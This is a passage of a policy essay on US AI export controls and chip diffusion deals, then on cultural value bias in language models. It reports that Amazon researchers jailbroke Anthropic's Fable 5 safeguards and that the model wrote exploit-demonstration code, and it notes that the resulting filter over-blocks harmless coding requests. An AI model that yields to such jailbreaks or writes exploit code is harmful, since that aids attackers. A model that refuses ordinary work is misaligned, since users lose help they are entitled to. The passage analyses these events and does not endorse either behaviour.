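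In May 2025, just before companies had to begin complying, BIS announced that it would withdraw the framework and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from US partner countries. Objections from other countries therefore carried some weight, but the Trump administration also had its own reasons to want more chip sales. BIS had been free to act alone when it capped Poland's chips in January, and it was still free to do so when it dropped the cap in May.

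### The November 2026 rule on data centres

For the next year and a half, chip controls left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could often rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 15 November 2026, BIS released a rule that BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

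The official texts now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the term. They are about ordinary AI and the chips that run it, not systems that far outperform humans.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes for other countries:

1. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 chips on the White House's 2025 conversion.
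2. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips, because BIS thinks these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up in the wrong hands.
3. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, add licence requirements or downgrade their standing in the export control system.

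The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, which BIS does not regard as a comparable threat.

A data centre in Malaysia that kept serving Chinese companies would risk its supply of new chips. The rule also covers chips the centre already has. An operator that was serving Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule took effect has 90 days to obtain a licence, or it may face future restrictions. Morrison Foerster notes that the control can apply when an owner changes how it uses its chips, even if it took no part in the original sale. The firm also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Washington can therefore change the terms after a country has attracted data centres under them.

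These changes require Malaysian companies to take the American side in a rivalry that Malaysia may prefer to stay out of, though they don't require Malaysia to change how it chooses its government or what its citizens may read. The threat of penalties also gives the government a strong reason to change its laws, even though BIS did not write those laws for it. For example, the government could need new powers to find out who owns a data centre's customers, so that Chinese companies can't hide behind local subsidiaries.

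The licence requirement for the five countries also favours American businesses. It does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters in the United States, provided someone reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian competitor needs. BIS has a security reason for the difference, since it can supervise an American company more easily. But Brazil will find it easier to rent computing power from an American company than to build its own.

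China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The five countries could therefore face pressure from both the United States and China.

### What Qatar agreed to

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department announced what it calls a Super Intelligence Partnership with Qatar. The department will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

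The announced conditions all concern security, covering who can enter the buildings, who can use the chips remotely, and how customers' identities are checked. BIS will monitor compliance for as long as the arrangement lasts. The department mentions no change to Qatari law, no standard for AI models and no condition on human rights or political reform.

The department also says the deal follows a May 2025 economic partnership, which it values at $1.2 trillion and which includes Qatari investment in the United States. It does not say that Qatar had to invest to get the chips. But any government that wants the same treatment might reasonably suspect a connection, and poorer countries could not match Qatar's investment.

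Qatar was in the framework's middle tier, where the basic cap would have been about 50,000 chips until 2027. It now has permission for six times that number, without the public conditions on censorship and surveillance that a trusted company would have faced. Qatar is a hereditary monarchy, and the deal resembles Atoms for Peace in that nothing in the announced terms would change the country's form of government.

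The United States has treated the United Arab Emirates in much the same way. In July 2026 it made it easier to export AI chips, military equipment and commercial satellites to the country. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) connects the decision with the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. If it got help against Iran, no published chip condition would show it. The written terms of these deals are good evidence of what the United States wants done with the chips, but weaker evidence of what else it wants from the buyer.

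Qatar could have refused the deal without economic ruin, because it is rich from gas and has other ways to invest. Refusing American terms in 2029 could be harder, because by then Qatar may have hundreds of thousands of chips that need replacing and businesses that depend on them. Two-thirds of the permitted chips will be in data centres that American companies run. The department did not publicly explain what happens after 2028 or how Qatar could amend the terms.

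### Selling the whole stack

The United States also offers AI as a package. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. Companies form groups and propose a full "stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications, along with security for all of them. The government can help them sell it abroad through loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

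The order calls for "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" to be adopted worldwide, which is the clearest official statement that the United States wants to spread more than hardware. It is also meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order does not define "governance models", which could mean technical rules for testing and security or the American preference for light regulation.

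The order also directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation that suits American AI, and to study foreign regulations that make American products less competitive. An American diplomat could use this as a mandate to argue against a strict AI law. That would be ordinary lobbying unless the diplomat made the sale of the package depend on dropping the law, which would place a condition on the country's domestic regulation. The order does not set such a condition for buyers.

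In November 2026, the Commerce Department selected the program's first 33 packages, each involving several companies, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). From 30 November, companies could apply for support to sell to particular foreign customers. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reports that federal help remains conditional even for selected packages.

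Supplying chips and AI packages on American conditions is what Ikenberry and Kupchan call external inducement, with a reward in place of a threat. A buyer could end up using American standards without admiring them. Suppose a health ministry buys an American package for its hospitals. Its engineers learn the American tools, its suppliers build software to fit them, and its safety office starts to rely on the seller's tests. After five years the ministry may regard those methods as its own, or may find them too expensive to replace. Either way, the country has adopted American standards without the contract requiring it.

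The program may have much less influence than this. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could end up approving deals that companies would make anyway. Buyers would then be responding to price and quality, and the order's language about governance would matter little. Applications have only just opened, so there is no record of completed sales to judge by.

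### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to finished chips. On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) and *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) both list these ten. Reports that mention nine countries leave out the United States.

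The signatories committed to very little. They recorded a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, according to the State Department, quoted in Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat protecting these as a shared task. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial sites, and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions.

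Signing did not protect a country from American controls either. On the day Singapore signed, BIS released the rule that placed it among the five countries needing new licences. Singapore joined the working groups but was not exempted from the rule.

Some of the American money behind Pax Silica is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

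A smaller project could have more effect on a partner's institutions. The State Department wants to spend up to $50 million on a system that checks the origin of AI-related cargo, starting with Panama's ports and customs service. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that officials chose Panama partly because its government was interested. The system would combine shipping and customs records and use AI to help identify suspicious shipments. Panama's law would still govern customs decisions, but the American-funded system would influence which cargo moves quickly and whose data officials see. Panama would therefore have good reason to ask who can change the system's rules.

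The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacks the whole scheme in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calling the ten governments "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The charge of exclusion is fair, since the group exists largely to reduce dependence on China. But the declaration restricts no trade, so "blockading" better describes the American chip controls.

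### Sorting the conditions

The published terms fall into four categories: security (protecting chips and models), commercial alignment (whom a country's companies may buy from, sell to or invest in), domestic regulation (changes to a country's own rules), and rights and political values.

| Arrangement | Security | Commercial alignment | Domestic regulation | Rights or political values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
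| Diffusion Framework, withdrawn | Guarded sites, audits, chip counts | Dropping advanced Chinese equipment; American rules on investing in China | Aligned export controls, clean energy and technology security, for the higher cap | No use of chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or repression |
| November 2026 rule | Licences and customer checks | Limits on serving Chinese companies; easier terms for American ones | No required law, but penalties for tolerating evasion | None announced |
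| Qatar deal | Control of access, customer checks, American monitoring | Two-thirds of the chips reserved for American-run data centres | None announced | None announced |
| AI exports program | Secure products that comply with export controls | Preference for a complete American package | An aim to spread American governance models, but no condition on buyers | None announced |
| San Francisco Declaration | Shared protection of sensitive technology | Cooperation on supply chains | A proposed group on innovation policy, but no required law | None announced |

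The last column is empty for every surviving arrangement. The domestic regulation column is also nearly empty if one counts only firm conditions, not hopes or pressure. No arrangement under either administration required a country to hold elections, reform its courts or change its constitution. The most common demand, in both security and commercial forms, is to keep chips away from China.

When the terms include no conditions on rights, the United States is imposing less, which the buying country's government will usually welcome. But a citizen whose government uses American chips to read their messages might have preferred a condition on surveillance. The Diffusion Framework placed more conditions on buyers and would also have given such a citizen some protection, at least on paper. The written terms of the current policy don't show whether it reflects respect for other countries or indifference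 to how they use the chips.

### Sovereignty against global governance

The Trump administration describes its policy as a defence of national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. He favoured cooperation among independent nations. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that no country can realistically build every part of AI for itself, and that a country exercises its sovereignty by choosing and using the best technology available.

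This argument is reasonable, because a global regulator could impose one set of rules on countries with very different needs, and powerful autocracies would have a say in them. A purchase is narrower, and each government can decide whether to buy. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, similarly sees the United States as the world's supplier of advanced computing power and wants it to export to everyone except China. The Qatar deal supports Kratsios to some extent, because the Commerce Department announced no demand about how Qatar governs itself.

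Other parts of the policy do not fit his account well. The November rule threatens governments that fail to stop evasion of a rule they had no part in making. The July 2025 order is meant to spread American governance models worldwide. The AI Action Plan, which Kratsios signed the same month and Chiang reproduces, describes the president's vision as "global AI dominance". A country that rejects a world regulator while licensing chips worldwide keeps much of the governing of AI for itself.

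The loss of a shared body also matters for legitimacy. For an institution to be legitimate, Buchanan and Keohane require the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies and some way to revise the institution's terms. Brazil, like any member of the public, can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but it has no vote. An international body might also have treated Brazil badly, but Brazil would at least have had a formal place in it from which to object.

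The most serious criticism of export promotion is that it creates the dependence that makes later pressure effective. American officials say openly that they want to reduce dependence on adversaries, and the Biden White House wanted the world to run on "American rails". A country that moves from Chinese equipment to a full American package changes which foreign government can cut it off, and may also lose the means to switch back. Singh and Sengupta's formula doesn't account for this, because imported chips raise a country's compute score even if someone else decides whether the country can replace them.

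Kratsios replies that complete self-sufficiency is out of reach, and for nearly every country he is right. Dependence on a reliable supplier can also be worth accepting, as Japan and Germany have long done for their defence. But a country that owns its data centres, can run open-weight models and buys from several suppliers can survive a cut-off much better than one that rents a complete service from one company. The American program promotes the complete package, and the November rule makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to build data centres in five large markets.

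Much therefore depends on whether buyers can trust Washington to keep supplying them. The US government unilaterally changed the rules for middle-tier countries in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026. In June 2026 it also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, which showed customers abroad how quickly access can end.

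## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline worldwide

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered a stop to foreigners' use of two AI models that stayed on their developer's servers. It used the same body of law as the American chip rules, which govern hardware that a buyer keeps. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and three days later neither was available to customers anywhere. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong protections against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against hackers.

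### From the order to the restoration

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter legally imposed a licence requirement, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and it covered foreign companies and anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States.

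Americans could have kept using both models under these terms. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

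Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws. It later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading security experts also said weaker models had the same problem. The government may have known more than it disclosed. On the public evidence, Fable does not seem to have given attackers much they could not get elsewhere.

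On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after they had lost it. News reports give either 30 June or 1 July as the date of the restoration.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

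### Whether answering a question is an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil, called a *deemed export*, even if the design never leaves the country. The Commerce Department's letter required a licence to send Fable or Mythos abroad, and applied the deemed-export idea by also requiring one to "release" either model to a foreigner.

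The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that certain transactions now need a licence. It has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. According to Rozenshtein, the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

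The main legal objection is that foreigners who use Fable never receive the model. They send questions to a server and get answers back, without seeing the weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It had also classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

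The government could try to meet this objection in several ways:

- *Controlling the weights.* This fits the law best, but ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be the people needed to fix the safeguards.
- *Controlling the answers.* An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular answers.
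- *Treating access as a route to copying.* A rival developer can train its own model on Fable's answers. But programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. Harvard Law Review therefore doubts that the mere possibility of copying turns access into a release.

The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted citizens of every foreign country. It did not explain how anyone might use the models for military intelligence. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had a plausible legal framework. Harvard Law Review, writing after the text was available, found the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and its argument about ordinary users is hard to answer.

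Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued in Washington on 23 June. Its developers work in Canada and had lost access to the model, as Business Today (2026) reports. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Congress had protected "informational materials" from this kind of restriction. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. The court therefore never ruled on whether using a model is an export, and the government can make that argument again.

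### What allies said and did

The order made no exception for allies. The Diffusion Framework had placed Britain and Japan in a favoured group, but the June letter applied equally to British and Russian citizens. British users got no exemption even though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic check Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

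American organisations then got Mythos back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international Glasswing partners and some domestic ones. These partners use Mythos to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, so the delay mattered more to them than the loss of Fable did to most customers.

Europeans reacted publicly within a day, and Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) takes its title from that reaction. Such a warning does not commit a government to spend money or change a law. American decisions ended the shutdown. Anthropic's account of the talks mentions the US government, Amazon and other partners, but no foreign government. Alternatives to American AI take years to build, so allies could do little before Fable came back.

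Foreign governments were not much better informed by August. The White House had completed a framework for giving the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, but kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to Axios. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, describes the June order as part of a wider change. Decisions about who may use these models are, in its account, moving from open politics into national security, where governments explain much less.

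### A licensing system in practice

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that seemed to rule out licensing. It called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government could review a new model for up to 30 days, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or clearance (HSF Kramer, 2026).

OpenAI was next to launch a major model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The first users appeared to be only American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), so foreign customers again had to wait. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

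Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He made the case in the legal publication Lawfare in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and determines when the public can have it. A company can legally refuse a request, but after June it knows what might happen if it does. Officials have sometimes spoken in similar terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In October the Pentagon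 official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

"Licensing" describes what happened to GPT-5.6 better than "voluntary" does, because OpenAI launched when the government was ready and had just seen a competitor lose its best products. The administration can point out that no law requires approval and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. Two cases in one month are also little evidence of a system. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

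Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the one the government used in June had no published criteria and gave an applicant no way to find out why it failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after customers had started using the model. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell a safety decision from a punishment. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

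One of Conner's open questions, whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, is especially important for other countries. An ally that plans to use the next American model to protect its power grid cannot tell whether it will get the model at the same time as American utilities, later, or not at all. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and give itself the power to override a restriction. Foreign users would benefit from public rules, but the politicians who wrote them would answer only to American voters.

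Conner also fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before letting a company release it. He offers no evidence that this has happened. If an administration did this, people abroad would also receive the altered model, and control over access would become a way to spread that administration's opinions.

### What was imposed on other countries

The June order did not impose American values or institutions on anyone. The United States stopped the supply and later resumed it, without making demands of other governments or requiring them to change their laws. The most lasting effect on foreign users was the stricter filter, which resulted from a settlement between an American company and the American government. A programmer in Lisbon now has more harmless requests blocked, but a rule about hacking has little political content.

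The immediate harm was also modest. Few organisations can have depended on Fable, which was three days old, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's.

Even so, people in every other country were subject to a decision they had no part in. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known account of why this can be wrong even when it does little harm. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests and opinions. He later applied the idea to relations between states.

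American power over access to frontier models fits this definition fairly well. The government cut off foreign users without warning them, consulting their governments or publishing its evidence, and it restored access when its own officials were satisfied. On Pettit's view, the restoration did not end the domination, because the government can cut off access again at any time. That possibility can affect how other countries behave even if Washington never threatens them or interferes. For example, a finance minister whose tax office runs on an American model might quietly drop a plan to tax American technology companies.

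A defender of the order can answer that a supplier may withhold a product it considers dangerous. Countries often refuse to export weapons, and they don't ask the buyers for permission. If Fable really could have helped strangers hack banks and power stations, consulting every affected government first would have been reckless. Foreign governments would also have gained from a quick decision, since hackers attack them too.

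This is a good argument for letting the government stop a release, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair and set out in law. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the June order, which sorted people by nationality. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable, while a British hospital's security team could not. The government might reply that it was worried about foreign intelligence services and that American police can more easily arrest an American, but much the same capability was available from other models, including a Chinese one. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, gives this as a reason the restriction was so difficult to sustain.

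Pettit treats only some refusals to sell as interference, such as when a pharmacist refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. By that test, both the buyer's need and the seller's reason matter. Few people urgently needed Fable after three days, so the order was at most a mild case of interference. The need will grow as countries come to rely on these models, and a reason that nobody outside the US government can examine will be much harder to accept.

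The defender's argument also concerns whether the government decided well, whereas Pettit objects to its power to decide without any check. The United States could reduce this domination, while keeping its ability to stop a dangerous release, by publishing its criteria for stopping a model, giving its reasons in writing and letting foreign users appeal. In an emergency it might have to act first, but it could still be required to explain its decision afterwards to the people it cut off.

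## American values in AI models sold abroad

The June order cut people abroad off from two American models. American models can also influence the people who still have access to them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague or move an ageing parent into a care home gets an answer that depends on judgements about duty, family and freedom. If those judgements are American, the United States could spread its values by being the main supplier, without attaching conditions to the sale. There is good evidence that most models lean towards Western values. The evidence that they change their users' values is much weaker, and nobody has shown that they have changed a whole society's values.

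### How values get into a model

Values enter a model at four stages:

1. *Training text.* A model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, and picks up attitudes that are common there. The developer selects the text but can select only from what people have written. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, in which creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the total. People who are rarely online leave little trace. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models represent the health attitudes of internet users more accurately than those of other people.
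2. *Ratings.* People compare possible answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Another AI model can also do the rating. The company chooses the raters and writes their instructions.
3. *Written principles.* Company staff write a model specification, sometimes called a "constitution", and train the model to follow it. Patell and Guest would add respect for other countries' sovereignty to this document.
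4. *Product rules.* A business that builds a service on the model adds its own instructions and filters. A foreign hospital or ministry can have a say here, within the limits that the supplier sets.

Companies make most of these decisions. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* notes that no common principles govern these decisions, so each company follows its own priorities. The US government has had little direct part in any of the four stages. The American values in these models come mainly from the English-language internet and the choices of company staff.

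Those choices are not always distinctively American. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources, for the constitution it published in 2023, and asked the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Drexel, however, thinks that the company's "constitutional AI" is meant to evoke the US Constitution.

### Placing a model on a cultural map

The best-known test of a model's values compares its answers with those of people in national surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to five of OpenAI's GPT models, the newest being GPT-4o. All five gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The journal PNAS Nexus published the study in 2024, and many researchers have since used its method.

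The method uses a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey, which has for decades measured people's beliefs in many countries. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with physical and economic security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

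Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used a version of this map to test four recent models on 40 countries. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. The researchers worked out each position in five steps:

1. They asked the model what share of a country's adults would choose each possible answer to ten survey questions. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.
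2. They turned the shares into an average answer. If a model predicted that half of adults would choose 4 on a ten-point scale and half would choose 8, the average was 6.
3. They put all the questions on a common scale by subtracting the average answer of everyone in the survey and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.
4. They averaged the scores that belong to each axis, which gave the model two coordinates for that country.
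5. They measured the straight-line distance from there to the country's real position, which they had calculated from survey answers in the same way.

The distance between two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Suppose a country's real position on the map is (0.30, 0.10) and the model puts it at (0.10, 0.25). The distance between the two points is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25. The average country in the study is 0.40 from the centre of the map, so this would be a fairly large error. But the distance alone doesn't show the direction of the error, and ten questions cover only a small part of any culture.

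### What tests of current models find

Daryani and colleagues asked models about "a population of adults" without naming a country. The models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the countries' real positions, while answers at the centre of the map would have been only about 0.40 away. The models' default answers therefore do not describe an average person worldwide.

Naming the country reduced the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24, so the models contain a good deal of information about how countries differ. Three of the four still placed countries too far towards self-expression: Qwen by 0.118, GPT-5.5 by 0.085 and Claude by 0.043. Gemini showed no such error. Average error by country ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

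The models' answers were also out of date. In countries whose values had changed measurably, they matched surveys an average of 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In ten countries where values had shifted steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only about half to two-thirds of the change. A ministry that used such a model to gauge public opinion would get a somewhat outdated picture of its citizens.

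Daryani and colleagues tested whether models can describe a country's values, not whether they give advice that respects them. Tao's method is closer to a test of advice, because the researchers tell the model to answer as an average human being and record its answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated that test on 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell on its self-expression side.

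The exact positions are much less reliable than this general lean. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, which uses larger units, GPT-4o was less than half a unit from the average that Tao and colleagues had found for GPT models. But GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, was about three units from GPT-4o. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as the gap between some countries. To separate real differences from noise, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

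noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same question, σ_prompt is how much they vary when researchers reword the instructions, and σ_culture is how much average answers vary between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the difference the researchers want to measure, which happened in 49 of 117 cases.

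*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) adds that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues does not reliably predict its agreement on others. Too many tests have found a Western lean for it to be due to chance, but a claim that one model is "closest to Canada" deserves little trust.

### Whether the developer's nationality matters

If a Chinese model has Chinese values and an American model has American ones, a country that chooses a supplier is also choosing values. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues found some support for the premise in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in January 2026). They had models describe prominent figures from recent history and compared how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions made different moral judgements, and so did the same model in different languages.

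Tests of general moral attitudes give a different result. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, 20 times in each condition. One asked how much the model agreed with statements about topics like loyalty and purity, and the other asked whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

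The researchers compared answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same pattern of high and low ratings and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. On the questionnaire about loyalty and purity, all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the other questionnaire, the researchers left out five models that refused some of the questions, and the remaining 15 also answered more like Americans. On the questions about justifiable acts, the researchers' estimates imply that American models' similarity scores were roughly 0.32 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and Chinese models' scores were roughly 0.29 higher. The developer's nationality made very little difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean toward American answers only slightly.

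In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared eight models with six countries on cultural dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Five of the models were closest to the United States, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran. Because the study covered only six countries, the five models closest to the United States may be even closer to a country it left out.

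The findings of the two kinds of study are compatible. Chinese and American developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, which would give their models a similar outlook on divorce or loyalty. Developers and governments put more effort into shaping what a model says about particular leaders and events. *Faithful or evasive?* cites research in which models clustered more by training method than by the developer's nationality.

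Chinese models already reflect many of the same attitudes as American models, which weakens the case that an American lead in AI is needed to spread American values. For the same reason, a country worried about Western influence would not escape it by switching to a Chinese supplier.

### What models do to the people who use them

A Western answer can only affect users who pay attention to it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on people from different cultures. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one requesting leave from work. Some wrote alone, while others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

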